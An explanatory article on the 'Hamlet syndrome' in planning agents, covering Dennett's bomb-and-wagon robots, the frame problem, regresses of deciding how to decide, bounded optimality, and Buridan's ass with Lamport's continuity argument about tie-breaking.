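# The "Hamlet syndrome" in planning agents, and the built-in starting points that let them act

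## What is the "Hamlet syndrome" in a planning agent?

A planning agent is a system that chooses its actions by working out in advance what they would lead to. Examples include a chess program and a delivery robot that compares routes before it sets off. Deliberation is the computing such an agent does to decide what to do. It is usually worthwhile because looking ahead prevents mistakes, but it takes time, and a method for working out consequences does not in itself include a point at which to stop.

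"Hamlet syndrome" is an informal name for a planning agent's failure to move from deliberation to action while acting would still help. The name alludes to Shakespeare's prince, who spends most of the play thinking about a revenge that he keeps putting off. An agent does not have the syndrome if waiting is its best move, as when a trading program holds out for a better price, or if it has nothing useful left to do. A similar failure in people, who may study a decision for so long that they never make it, is often called analysis paralysis. Fear of a mistake tends to play a part in people, but a machine can stall purely because of how its designers organized its computation.

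### Dennett's three robots

The best-known illustration is in *Cognitive Wheels*, a 1984 paper by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It describes a robot, R1, whose only task is to fend for itself. R1's spare battery is on a wagon in a locked room with a time bomb that will soon go off. R1 finds the room and the key, and plans to get the battery out by pulling the wagon out of the room. It acts at once and gets the battery out in time, but the bomb is on the same wagon. R1 had that fact in its memory but did not infer that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb along too.

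The designers decide that a robot must deduce the side effects of its plans as well as the intended effects, so they build R1D1, the "robot-deducer". Facing much the same predicament, R1D1 comes up with the same plan and starts deducing its consequences. It proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, but the bomb explodes as the robot starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

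So the designers try to teach their next robot which implications matter. R2D1, the "robot-relevant-deducer", tags each implication as relevant or irrelevant to its task and ignores the irrelevant ones. They find it sitting "Hamlet-like" outside the room while the bomb ticks. When they shout at it to do something, it answers that it is "busily ignoring some thousands of implications". This bomb also goes off, while R2D1 is still adding each irrelevant implication it finds to its list of things to ignore.

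Sorting the relevant implications from the irrelevant ones fails because the robot has to produce an implication before it can tag it, so tagging only adds work. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, on the general point that in a system that reasons by logical deduction, every added axiom permits further conclusions and none removes any. Axioms about relevance therefore leave all the unwanted conclusions in place and add statements that they are irrelevant.

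Better information would not have helped R1D1 either. Dennett supposes that the robot knows the exact probability of every effect of its action that it could detect: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. It would still have to find the figure that matters among all the others. Dennett thinks it needs a way to ignore most of its knowledge without inspecting it first, but he says he has no solution.

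R1 acts too soon, which is the opposite of the Hamlet syndrome. Much of the story's force comes from showing how fixing one fault causes the other. The robots are fictional, though, and an engineer who built them would presumably have added a time limit after the second explosion. Some real machines avoided R1D1's problem by working in very small worlds. An early version of Shakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI, had to deal with so few features of its surroundings that it could check them all.

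### The planning loop

Stalling is a risk for any agent that runs the standard planning loop, whether or not it reasons by formal deduction. *Practical Reasoning Agents*, a set of lecture slides for the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, gives the loop in its simplest form. The agent repeats five steps:

1. observe the world;
2. update its internal model, that is, its beliefs;
3. choose a goal to achieve next;
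4. find a plan that would achieve it;
5. carry out the plan.

The slides use "deliberation" only for choosing the goal and call the search for a plan "means-ends reasoning". Both are deliberation in the broader sense, because the agent is still computing what to do.

In program form, choosing and planning are calls to two procedures, and the line that carries out the plan runs only after both have returned. Nothing in the loop guarantees that they will. The slides describe a milder problem, which is that both procedures take time and the world may change while they run. Rao (2013), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, treats this problem as part of designing any rational agent. The agent has to balance the time it spends thinking against the time it needs to act, and classical planning, which looks for ways to reach a given goal, covers only one aspect of that.

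How much the lost time matters depends on the setting. Suppose the bomb will explode ten minutes after the robot first looks into the room, and pulling the wagon out takes two minutes. The robot can deliberate for eight minutes and still save the battery, but if it deliberates for a ninth, it will lose the battery however good its plan is.

In most settings, the damage from delay is more gradual. The agent bases its plan on what it observed, but the world keeps changing while it plans. If a robot spends thirty seconds planning a path through a crowded hall, the people it planned to avoid will have moved by the time it finishes. If it notices this and starts again, and plans no faster than before, the new path will also be out of date. The robot could go on planning indefinitely, even though each round of planning ends and each decision to start again makes sense. Dennett makes a strong version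 of this point, arguing that a creature that can solve any problem given a million years is not in fact intelligent, because it does not have that long to act.

### "When to stop thinking"

The most quoted description of the difficulty is the one philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor gave in 1987, "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He meant it as an account of the frame problem, a puzzle from AI research. Researchers have largely solved the original puzzle, which was much narrower, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains, but Hamlet's problem remains.

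The narrow version goes back to a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted to describe actions in mathematical logic. Suppose a program has two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. The program paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. A person would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden, but the two rules only establish that the object is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour.

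The obvious repair is to add a rule, or "frame axiom", for each property that an action leaves unchanged, such as a rule that moving an object does not change its colour. With *M* actions and *N* properties, this requires almost *M* × *N* extra rules. A modest robot with 100 actions and 500 properties to keep track of would need close to 50,000.

Logicians wanted to replace all these rules with a single default, the "common sense law of inertia". Under this law, we assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express such a default because it never lets new information cancel an old conclusion. If we learn that someone moved an object into a pot of paint, for example, we must drop the conclusion that its colour stayed the same. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel a conclusion. The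 work took some years and met several awkward counterexamples, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

An agent with one of these logics can still fail to stop reasoning. The encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. It has to update the cup's position but can leave the room temperature and the teapot's position as they were. If a spoon was resting in the cup, though, the spoon has moved too. The law of inertia lets the robot assume that everything else stayed the same once it has found all the exceptions, but it has no obvious way to know when it has found them all. Most programs of this type update only what the goal directly involves, a policy that the AI researcher Drew McDermott named after the advice to let sleeping dogs lie. This keeps the computation short, but the program loses track of the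 spoon.

An agent can also have the Hamlet syndrome without having the frame problem. The rules of chess fix exactly what each move changes, so a chess program has no frame problem, but it could still go on computing until it lost on time.

Hayes objected to Fodor's use of the term "frame problem", writing that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas" (quoted in Sperber and Wilson's *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, 1996). *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) also rejects the label but takes the underlying worries seriously, and divides them in two. "The problem of turning stones" is how to ignore irrelevant things without first examining them. "Hamlet's problem" is how to conclude that one has thought enough and should act. R2D1 has both problems, which is one reason people treat them as one.

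How serious Hamlet's problem is depends on what we require of a rational agent. Fodor holds that a rational mind forms its beliefs from all the relevant evidence available to it. Sperber and Wilson reply that no mind does this, and that nobody should want one that did. In their example, a cook decides to make osso bucco for Granny because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant known for the dish. With more thought, the cook might have remembered her saying that good veal is impossible to find these days. The choice was still reasonable, because thinking takes time and effort, and a sensible standard of rationality allows for that.

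They use this to answer Fodor's question. A person always has several lines of thought competing for the same mental resources, and one that stops yielding anything loses out to the others. The mind only has to be sensitive to whether each line's yield is rising or falling, and need not calculate its value. Sperber and Wilson admit that such a rough mechanism would let many useless thoughts continue and would cut off some with great hidden potential. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* also criticizes Fodor's principle of rationality, arguing that it is impossible to satisfy and should be replaced by one that an agent could satisfy, at least in principle.

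Fodor replies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, that an appeal to human limitations leaves open where to draw the boundary between what an agent considers and what it ignores. He seems right, but his objection concerns the harder problem of stopping deliberation at a good moment, after the robot has noticed the bomb and before it starts considering irrelevant facts about elephants. Making deliberation stop at all is much easier, and a timer would do it. An agent with the Hamlet syndrome has failed at this easier task, quite possibly because its designers were trying so hard to make it stop at the right moment.

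### Four ways of stalling

R1D1 and R2D1 stall because there are too many consequences to examine. An agent can also stall because it has too many plans to compare. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million six-step plans. Faster hardware helps only to a limited extent, since each extra step of looking ahead multiplies the work by ten.

The agent may also get stuck deciding whether it has thought enough. It can deliberate about that decision, then about how long that deliberation should take, and so on. *Defeasible Decisions* attributes Hamlet's problem to this regress, and avoids it by not requiring the top level of reasoning to be optimal.

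Sometimes the agent finishes evaluating its options but still can't settle on one, because two of them come out equal or nearly equal. It may freeze, or it may dither, switching repeatedly between options without carrying any of them through. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) catalogues such faults in software that steers an agent around a grid, including paralysis, "flip–flop" and "tie break thrashing". He classes them as forms of neurosis, meaning behaviour that is internally coherent but misaligned with reality. A dithering robot keeps moving, so its fault is harder to spot than R2D1's. More thinking might not help it either, since the two options may really be equally good.

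An agent can also stall after settling on a plan if it keeps reconsidering it. In one of the later versions of the loop in *Practical Reasoning Agents*, the agent reconsiders its intentions, meaning the goals and plans it has settled on, after every action. According to the slides, an agent that reconsiders constantly may spend too little time working towards its goals and so never achieve them. (An agent that reconsiders too seldom keeps working at a goal that has become impossible or pointless.) Stalling through constant reconsideration is awkward to diagnose because each reconsideration can be perfectly sensible. R1D1 was wasting its time on the wheels, but an agent that stops to check its route because a door has just closed has a good reason to stop. It can still use up its whole shift if it makes forty such checks.

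Different kinds of stall need different remedies. A time limit would have got R2D1 moving, but it would do little for a robot that flips between two doorways, because that robot decides quickly each time but doesn't stick to its decision. The escape policies that Howard pairs with his catalogue include short commitments and a margin that makes the agent slower to switch, neither of which would have hurried R1D1 through its proofs. The kinds can also combine, as when an agent reopens its plan after every step and risks running into a tie each time.

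### The prime mover

"Prime mover" is an informal name for something the designer fixes in advance to get the agent to act, and that the agent does not have to justify. The term recalls Aristotle's prime mover, which sets other things in motion but is not itself moved by anything. In a planning agent, it can be something simple, such as a standing motive to keep the battery charged, a rule for when to stop computing, a commitment to the plan already under way, or a default action for when deliberation has produced no decision.

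The agent must be able to use the starting point without justifying it. If R2D1 had a time limit of five minutes but had to establish that five minutes was the right limit before obeying it, the robot would have to deliberate about the limit too, and would still be outside the door. Someone else must have justified the starting point, or at least chosen it, beforehand.

The sources offer several guesses about how people manage without a designer. Sperber and Wilson suggest that lines of thought compete. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* proposes that emotion helps people cope with some of the frame problems in practical decisions. Dennett considers habit. Someone making a midnight sandwich probably has ready-made routines for spreading mayonnaise and getting things out of the fridge, and can combine them without much thought. Dennett leaves open whether such routines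 would be enough. He also suspects that people avoid disaster less by planning well than by remembering others' mistakes and checking often as they go.

His robots already have a prime mover of a sort, since R1's makers gave it the task of looking after itself. R2D1 faces much the same test, presumably with the same task, and sits still. An agent can therefore have a standing motive and still stall, because the motive gives it a reason to save the battery but doesn't determine when it should stop reasoning about the battery and pull the wagon. A prime mover also doesn't ensure that the resulting action is good. R1's readiness to act was a prime mover too, and it led R1 to act on the first plan that would get the battery out.

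## Why can't an agent simply reason about when to stop reasoning?

An engineer could let R2D1 decide when to stop reasoning, rather than fix a time limit in advance. Before each inference, the robot would estimate whether the inference was worth the time it would take. This is called metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning, and many working programs do some of it. But metareasoning also takes time, so the robot would have to decide how long to spend on it, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on.

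An agent that reasons about when to stop reasoning faces a regress of deciding how to decide. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates this with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. She has to choose an amount, but also a method for choosing it, such as a rule of thumb or a detailed forecast. She also has to choose whether to pick the method on impulse or think about which one suits her, and there is no obvious level at which these choices end.

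### The argument, premise by premise

The regress depends on five steps:

1. An agent settles every decision by some method, even if the method is only to take the first option that comes up.
2. Methods differ in how long they take and how good their results are, so an agent can choose its method well or badly.
3. Choosing a method is therefore a further decision.
4. A rational agent makes that further decision before it uses the method.
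5. By premise 1, it settles the further decision by some method too, which it must already have chosen, and so on without end.

This leads to two different complaints. One is that the agent never acts, because it has infinitely many decisions to make first. This complaint depends on premise 4, which is false of ordinary software. For example, a chess program that searches for ten seconds because its programmer wrote that limit into the code has never decided to use that method.

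The other complaint is that wherever the agent stops, it stops without a reason. Suppose it has a reason for its action, a reason for the method that produced the action, and a reason for choosing that method, and then stops. It has nothing to support the last reason, and the others depend on it. The chess program avoids the first complaint but not the second, since nothing in it explains why ten seconds is better than eight.

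Only the first complaint would keep a robot standing outside a door. But the second can turn into the first if a designer requires the robot to justify every method before using it, which makes premise 4 true of the robot.

### Does the regress settle down?

In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that acting intelligently can't always require intelligent planning beforehand, because that planning would need planning too, in an endless regress. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that some endless regresses are harmless. If, from some level up, each level recommends the same thing as the level below, the agent can stop there without losing anything. In a vicious regress, the higher levels keep overturning the recommendations of the lower ones.

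Mongin's own example is a vicious regress, adapted from a more abstract framework that he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988. A firm has to decide how many workers to employ at each wage. Suppose the best number is ten when the wage is low and six when it is high. The firm pays programmers the same wage as everyone else to work this out, and their first calculation leaves out what they cost. A second calculation that includes their pay may give a different answer, but it also has a cost, which only a third calculation can take into account.

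Mongin shows that the answers need never settle by assuming that a rule costs more to work out the more distinct decisions it contains. The rule "ten workers at the low wage, six at the high wage" contains two. At the second level, the firm can save money by replacing it with a rule that contains only one, either "hire ten" if the wage is low or "hire six" if it is high. But the firm then needs a second-level rule for picking between these two, and that rule also has two possible results, so the third level replaces it in the same way. The firm keeps saving money at one level by moving the work up to the next. On this assumption, the regress settles only if the best number of workers is the same at every wage.

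Mongin acknowledges that the example depends heavily on its set-up. The wage affects the cost of calculation at every level, and he says the regress would look completely different if it did not. He also describes his conclusion as an argument, not an impossibility theorem. The example proves that a regress can fail to settle, but it doesn't show how often a real agent would face such a regress.

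A robot can't reason through infinitely many levels in a finite time, because each level would take at least one tick of its processor's clock. Mongin raises the possibility of completing infinitely many levels in answer to the objection that people can only reason through finitely many stages. For example, if the first level took half a second, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, the whole series would take one second.

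Mongin also describes a routine that makes the regress harmless. The agent optimizes up to some chosen level, and above that it accepts the recommendation from the level below, so the recommendations stop changing. He grants that the routine may be grossly inefficient and says that an agent following it isn't really optimizing. An agent with a battery to rescue could tolerate that, but it would still have to choose the level, and calculating the best choice would add another level.

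Economists also worry about the regress. The statistician Leonard Savage observed in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. A common approach is to assume that people choose imperfect actions but choose the best method of thinking, given its cost. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) opens with Savage's question and takes up the objection that someone who can't find the best action probably can't find the best method either.

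In one of his examples, a person can take $100 or a prize that is worth $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The person has all the information needed to choose correctly but may not know what it implies. So besides choosing right away, the person could test the number, use a quicker approximation, or buy a book of algorithms. The person may not know how hard the test is or whether their calculator can handle it, but they could investigate that too. Each way of resolving an uncertainty brings new uncertainties, which the person could also try to resolve.

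Lipman asks whether this expansion ever reaches a point where it adds nothing. That would be a set of options which already includes every way of reducing the person's uncertainty about the options in the set. If *U*(*O*) is the uncertainty about a set of options *O*, and *D* gives the options available under that uncertainty, he is looking for a set with

*O* = *D*(*U*(*O*)).

Mathematicians call this a fixed point. Going up through levels one, two, three and so on forever does not always reach it. Each level contains only questions about the levels below, so no level contains a procedure that does one computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on through all of them. That procedure appears only after the whole infinite series, and it brings its own uncertainty. Lipman therefore continues the series with transfinite numbers, which let mathematicians keep counting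 after an infinite sequence. He proves that a long enough series always reaches a fixed point if there is a cap, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the uncertainty a single computation can use.

The ordinary infinite series is enough if computations have finitely many possible results, take a limited number of steps and draw on finitely many levels. A robot with a deadline and a fixed amount of memory plausibly meets these conditions.

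At the fixed point, every option is available, including every way of thinking further. Lipman argues that the only assumption we can then make is that the person takes whichever option seems best. This is a good answer to the economists' problem, because they can describe someone as both limited and choosing the best-looking method without contradicting themselves.

Lipman's result is much less useful as advice to an agent because, as he acknowledges, his proof shows that a fixed point exists without giving a way to construct it. Only the economist who builds the model works through the levels of the hierarchy, not the person in it. Thorstad complains that models of this type are far removed from the situation of a real, limited decision-maker. Lipman could reply that the person never has to think about the hierarchy, but then the hierarchy can't be what gets the person to act. The model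 takes as given how good each option looks to the person before any computation, which Lipman calls a "gut-level" view. The person in effect acts on this first impression of the options, one of which is to think more. The impression may be badly wrong, and no procedure in the model can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

### What would make stopping rational?

In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), Lin starts from the fact that people in daily life move up a level or two at most before they stop. He wants to explain what would make it rational to stop there, and he connects his solution with "adaptive rationality", the general idea that a simple method can be rational because it suits the environment in which the agent uses it. For example, if someone always takes the first free parking space near the station and has never compared other ways of parking, she has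 arguably done nothing wrong as long as the habit works well in that town.

This kind of view answers the second complaint by allowing the reason for stopping to lie outside the agent's own thinking. But the agent may then be unable to tell whether it has such a reason. Two drivers may have done the same amount of thinking and feel equally sure of themselves, even though only one has a habit that suits the town.

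Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* examines a parallel regress, in which an agent is unsure which norms to follow. For example, utilitarianism and Kant's ethics may conflict, and she may be unsure which is correct. She could follow the theory she thinks most likely to be true, a rule called My Favorite Theory, or choose the act that is most likely to be permissible, a rule called My Favorite Option. If she is unsure which rule to use, she seems to need a third-order rule, and so on.

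Tarsney states the problem for an "unbounded" agent, one that can carry out any computation instantly and without using up any resources. Such an agent has no trouble with time, but the second complaint still applies to it. Roughly, he argues that a sensible agent will have at least a little doubt about norms at every level. If a norm applied to her only when she accepted it, or accepted a higher norm that told her how to handle her doubts about it, she would never be permitted to do anything, even with unlimited computing power. Tarsney finds that conclusion unacceptable and infers that at least one norm must apply to agents whether or not they believe it, a position he calls externalism. He counts Lin as an externalist of a different sort.

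Tarsney considers two ways to avoid externalism. The first is to show that the levels converge. Suppose the moral theories an agent takes seriously score an act between 0 and 10. If every second-order rule compromises between those scores, the range might narrow to 3–7, and then to 4–6 at the third order. Trammell (2021) proves that the hierarchy converges to a precise value under certain conditions. Tarsney objects that these conditions are strong. The agent must take only finitely many norms seriously at each level, and all of them must score every option on a common scale and compromise between the scores from the level below. My Favorite Theory, for example, doesn't compromise, because it follows one theory and ignores the rest.

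The second way out comes from the philosopher Andrew Sepielli, who distinguishes the doubts a person has from those she is conscious of. He wouldn't bet his life on which notes a guitar's strings are tuned to, but he can play an A7 chord on one without stopping to think. On a banjo, he has to work it out. Doubts that a person isn't conscious of don't prevent her from acting. This seems a plausible account of how people get anything done, and so of how they escape the first complaint. But Sepielli himself says it leaves the other problem unsolved, because a person who isn't conscious of her doubts may still be acting recklessly.

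Tarsney argues that the enkratic principle applies regardless of what an agent believes. Broadly, the principle is that agents should act on their own beliefs about what they have reason to do. In the precise form he focuses on, an agent should maximize expected "choiceworthiness", which is the strength of the reasons for an option, averaged across the theories she takes seriously and weighted by her confidence in each. Suppose she is 60% confident that eating meat is harmless and slightly better for her (+1), and 40% confident that it is a serious wrong (−10). Eating meat then has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4, so she should choose the vegetarian meal if it scores zero. Under My Favorite Theory, she should eat the meat. Tarsney thinks she should follow the calculation even if she doubts the principle behind it, so the regress stops at the second level.

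The regress alone does not single out this principle. Tarsney accepts that many norms could play the same role, and he has separate arguments for his choice. Some philosophers stop a level earlier by holding that the true moral norms bind everyone regardless of what they believe. A rule can still properly govern an agent that hasn't established that the rule is correct, and this applies to machines too. R2D1 could have used such a rule, but it would have needed a different one from Tarsney's. Working out expected choiceworthiness takes a real machine time, and his principle wasn't meant to determine how much time to spend on it.

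### Leaving the decision to the designer

Engineers usually have someone other than the agent choose its stopping point before it runs. Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, explains why the agent can't make this choice entirely by itself. Decision theory recommends the plan with the highest expected value, but in speed chess against a good program, you couldn't calculate that plan in time even if you knew exactly how the program worked. The economist Herbert Simon proposed that agents should "satisfice", or accept an option that is good enough. That requires less computation, but someone has to decide what counts as good enough, and Tash points out that this isn't obviously an easier problem than the original one.

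He tests metareasoning on an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking. An agent has to bet on which of two products is larger, such as 22 × 19 or 25 × 17. The numbers being multiplied are five-digit binary numbers, so each is between 16 and 31. The agent can guess, using its rough idea of the odds, or do the multiplication. An upper level of the program chooses between these by estimating how much the agent would lose by guessing wrong and how much work the multiplication would take. The upper level can't do the multiplication to find out whether the multiplication is worth doing, since that would use up the effort it is meant to save. It also doesn't compare the value of its own calculations with the effort they take.

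Hacking recognized that the upper level might need controlling too, but thought the work would shrink from level to level until it was safe to ignore. Tash replies that the upper level is more complicated to specify than either multiplying or guessing, and that it is only one of a great many that somebody could have written. Choosing among them is harder still. They may both be right. Hacking's point is about running time, and if the work does shrink quickly, a few levels of metareasoning won't stall the agent. Tash is asking why the program has this upper level and not another, and nothing in the program explains that choice.

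His alternative builds on work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who recast the problem in 1991 as one of design. Instead of asking what a limited agent should do at each moment, they asked which agent a designer should build, given the limits of the hardware. Russell and Devika Subramanian later gave a formal definition of a standard of this kind under the name "bounded optimality". For a machine *M* and an environment *E*, the bounded-optimal program is

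*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*),

where *l* ranges over all the programs that *M* can run, and *V* is how well *M* can expect to do in *E* when it runs *l*. The time that a program spends thinking needs no separate entry, because a program that thinks too long will get a worse result.

Suppose the bomb explodes after ten minutes and the robot needs two minutes to pull the wagon out. Suppose also that tests compare three programs, which let the robot think for one, five or nine minutes. With one minute, it notices the bomb on the wagon in 40% of runs, and with five, in 90%. Once it has noticed the bomb, it always saves the battery. With nine minutes, it always runs out of time. The five-minute program is therefore the best of the three. The robot running it doesn't know about the tests and doesn't need to, because it only has to think for five minutes and then go in.

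Under this standard, the best program can still make poor individual choices. Thorstad describes someone who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of the conference and meets a couple of other conditions. She passes up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and ends up in a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. Simon and many who followed him would call her booking rational because a sensible procedure produced it. Thorstad prefers to assess the two separately, so the procedure can be good even though the booking was a mistake. That seems the better way to talk about machines too. If a five-minute limit made the robot lose its battery in one run in ten, its designer can regret those runs and still keep the limit.

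Tash thinks the designer inherits the regress. Finding the best program for speed chess could be as hopeless as finding the best move. The designer's time is also limited, and she could ask how many time limits to test, and how long to spend deciding that. Tash concludes that rationality is a relation between an agent and a designer who judges it from outside, and that neither can apply the standard to themselves. The designer can judge whether the robot uses its time well, but someone else has to take the designer's place and treat her as the agent to judge whether she uses hers well.

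Still, the designer is in a much better position than the robot. She can spend weeks on a decision for which the robot has ten minutes, test in a simulator where mistakes do no damage, and spread the effort over every robot that will run the program. The robot's first problem is gone completely, because its program starts without needing to choose anything. The second problem now belongs to the designer, who can give some reasons for the five-minute limit. If we keep asking for reasons, she will eventually cite a practical constraint, such as a deadline that left her time to test only three limits.

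### The part an agent never examines

However many levels of review an agent has, some part of it, informally called its "boundary", goes unreviewed. Suppose a delivery company's robots plan their own routes. Every week, a program compares the routes with the actual delivery times and adjusts the planner. Every year, another program checks whether the weekly adjustments have helped and changes how the weekly program makes them. No program checks the yearly one, so it is part of the boundary. The company could add a program that checks the yearly one every ten years, but then the new program would be in the boundary instead.

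Each new layer requires many more tests. If it takes 100 deliveries to test one setting of the planner, comparing ten settings takes 1,000. Comparing ten methods of choosing the settings takes 10,000, and comparing ten ways of choosing the method takes 100,000. Engineers normally stop early because they expect each extra layer to improve results less than the one before. They are probably right in most cases, but they are generalizing from experience and have not tested the layers they decided not to build.

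A program can avoid the tower of layers by applying its review procedure to the procedure itself, so that there is no separate top level. But the first review must still use an unreviewed version of the procedure, and that version determines what counts as an improvement. If it measures success by the number of deliveries and ignores damaged parcels, it may approve a successor that does the same.

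An agent can work out some facts about how it uses its time without settling everything. If a robot takes an hour to find a faster route planner that saves one second per delivery, it recovers the hour after 3,600 deliveries. But the robot can't determine by counting deliveries whether the hour was a good use of time, because it never tried working on its battery use, which might have helped more.

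The need to act quickly also limits how much an agent can examine its own decisions. If a robot makes a decision every second and needs a minute to check whether each one was sound, an hour of driving creates 60 hours of checking. It could check a sample, or the general rule behind the decisions, but it can't justify each one as it goes. In traffic, it will therefore mostly act on rules it isn't examining at the time. If those rules are good, it is because someone tested them earlier or the robot has slowly corrected them since.

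## Can an agent freeze between two options it has already evaluated?

A time limit can end deliberation without producing a decision. If two plans look equally good when the time runs out, the agent has finished evaluating them but still has no reason to favour either.

The traditional illustration is Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey that stands exactly halfway between two identical bales of hay. It has no reason to prefer either bale, so it stays where it is and starves. The donkey is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher who never wrote about it. He held that when two courses of action seem equally good, a person can only suspend judgement until something changes, and later writers used the donkey to mock this view.

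The problem is older than Buridan. Aristotle mentioned a man, equally hungry and thirsty, who stands between food and drink. The Persian scholar al-Ghazali imagined a man who wants one of two similar dates, and thought the man would surely take one. In the seventeenth century, Spinoza accepted that a person in perfect balance would die, and said he didn't know whether to call such a person a man or an ass.

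### Picking without a reason

*Picking and Choosing* (Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser, 1977) distinguishes choosing an option, which means taking it because you prefer it to the others, from picking one, which means taking it even though you are indifferent between them. *Opting* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1985) gives the example of being offered a bowl of candies that all seem identical. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none, so you have a reason to take a candy but no reason to take one candy over another.

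The donkey is in the same position. It has a good reason to eat from one of the bales, and it starves only because it also needs a reason to prefer one bale to the other. An agent that can act without that second reason doesn't get stuck.

Supermarket shelves are the 1977 paper's standard example of picking. In *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected papers, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains that a shopper can pick between cans of soup that differ, as long as the shopper doesn't know how they differ or doesn't care. Ties are therefore common even though perfectly identical objects are rare. Ties can also occur when the stakes are high. Ullmann-Margalit points out that picking depends on the balance of reasons and not on low stakes, so a robot with two equally safe ways out of a burning building would have to pick one.

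Some philosophers deny that people ever really pick. Leibniz held that nobody can choose without a reason, and that perceptions too small to notice always settle the choice. The social theorist Jon Elster suggests that one option may just catch the eye. In *Don't Be an Ass*, Champagne (2015) objects that philosophers propose such hidden influences mainly to protect a theory, and that adding them turns picking back into choosing. The last point seems too strong, because a cause need not be a reason. If a program takes whichever of two equal options comes first in its list, the order causes the result, but the program doesn't prefer that option.

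A fixed order like this is the simplest way to settle an exact tie. Suppose a robot scores two doorways at 7.2 each. The rule "take the left door unless the right one has a higher score" sends it left, and the rule always gives an answer. A coin toss also works, because its result doesn't depend on the scores. Pettigrew describes a shopper who always takes the left-hand can. Because she has chosen her rule in advance, she doesn't hesitate at the shelf. Tossing a coin would also keep her from hesitating, but it might take more effort.

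Sometimes there are better reasons for a particular tie-breaking rule. When the evidence for and against a defendant balances, courts acquit, partly because society would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. If judges each broke such ties in their own way, the results could be haphazard or discriminatory. In machines, engineers can predict and test a fixed order. But if every warehouse robot goes to the left-hand charger whenever two score the same, a queue may form there. Choosing at random would spread the robots out.

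### Lamport's continuity argument

A tie-breaking rule only helps if the agent can tell whether there is a tie. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) argues that checking for a tie can take arbitrarily long. According to his principle, if a decision between separate options depends on something that varies continuously, such as a position or a time, no mechanism is guaranteed to make it within a fixed time.

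He proves it for the donkey as follows. Put one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1, and start the donkey at a position *x* between them. Let *A*ₜ(*x*) be its position after *t* seconds. For simplicity, suppose that the donkey stays at a bale once it gets there, so that

*A*ₜ(0) = 0 and *A*ₜ(1) = 1.

Lamport assumes that *A*ₜ(*x*), the donkey's position after *t* seconds if it starts at *x*, is a continuous function of *x*. Roughly, this means we can make the change in *A*ₜ(*x*) as small as we like by making a small enough change in *x*. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 must pass through every value in between. Some starting positions must therefore leave the donkey between the bales after *t* seconds, and continuity ensures there is a whole range of them. The range may be tiny, but it exists for every *t*, including a *t* long enough for the donkey to starve.

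The proof doesn't depend on how the donkey decides, so giving it a better rule doesn't help. Suppose it goes left whenever the distances to the two bales differ by less than a centimetre, and otherwise goes to the nearer bale. A donkey at the exact midpoint now goes left. If the right-hand bale is two centimetres nearer, it goes right. Somewhere between these starting positions, at the edge of what counts as a tie, its behaviour has to change from left to right, and by continuity it gets stuck at some positions near the change.

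Lamport makes the same point about a driver at an ungated railway crossing who resolves to stop whenever he can't decide if it is safe to cross. The driver still has to decide whether he can decide. Tossing a coin would leave him with a similar problem, because he would have to decide whether the situation was close enough to call for a toss.

Lamport argues that random disturbances, another commonly suggested tiebreaker, don't rule out an accidental freeze. He accepts that noise would prevent us from starving the donkey on purpose, just as tiny vibrations prevent anyone from balancing a ball on a knife edge. But if the ball lands near the edge at random, a vibration is as likely to keep it from falling as to knock it off.

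### Staying safe while undecided

At the railway crossing, a driver who hesitates can be hit by the train even when he could have safely crossed or waited. If he reaches the stop sign long before the train arrives, he crosses, and if he reaches it after the train has arrived, he waits. By continuity, some arrival times in between put the car on the track when the train gets there. Lamport thinks such accidents are very unlikely, but he says nobody knows whether that means once in an eon or once a year. A crossing gate would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the gate could come down on a car whose driver had hesitated.

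Lamport contrasts this with a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road, who has to pass it on the left or the right. If he keeps up his speed, he will crash from some starting positions. But if he slows down more the closer his path comes to the tree, he can stop before he might hit it. He may then take a long time to decide which way to go, but he won't crash. A designer can often protect a robot in the same way, by making sure it is safe while undecided.

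A continuous range of options doesn't always remove the problem. A pilot approaching a stationary balloon can turn, climb or dive by any amount. Suppose the plane can't stop, and that if it starts far enough east, west, up or down, it passes the balloon on that side. Lamport draws a large rectangle of starting positions. Planes that start on its edges pass the balloon on all sides, so the points where they pass form a closed loop around it. If we shrink the rectangle to a single point, the loop also shrinks continuously to a point, which it can't do without crossing the balloon. Some starting position must therefore lead to a collision.

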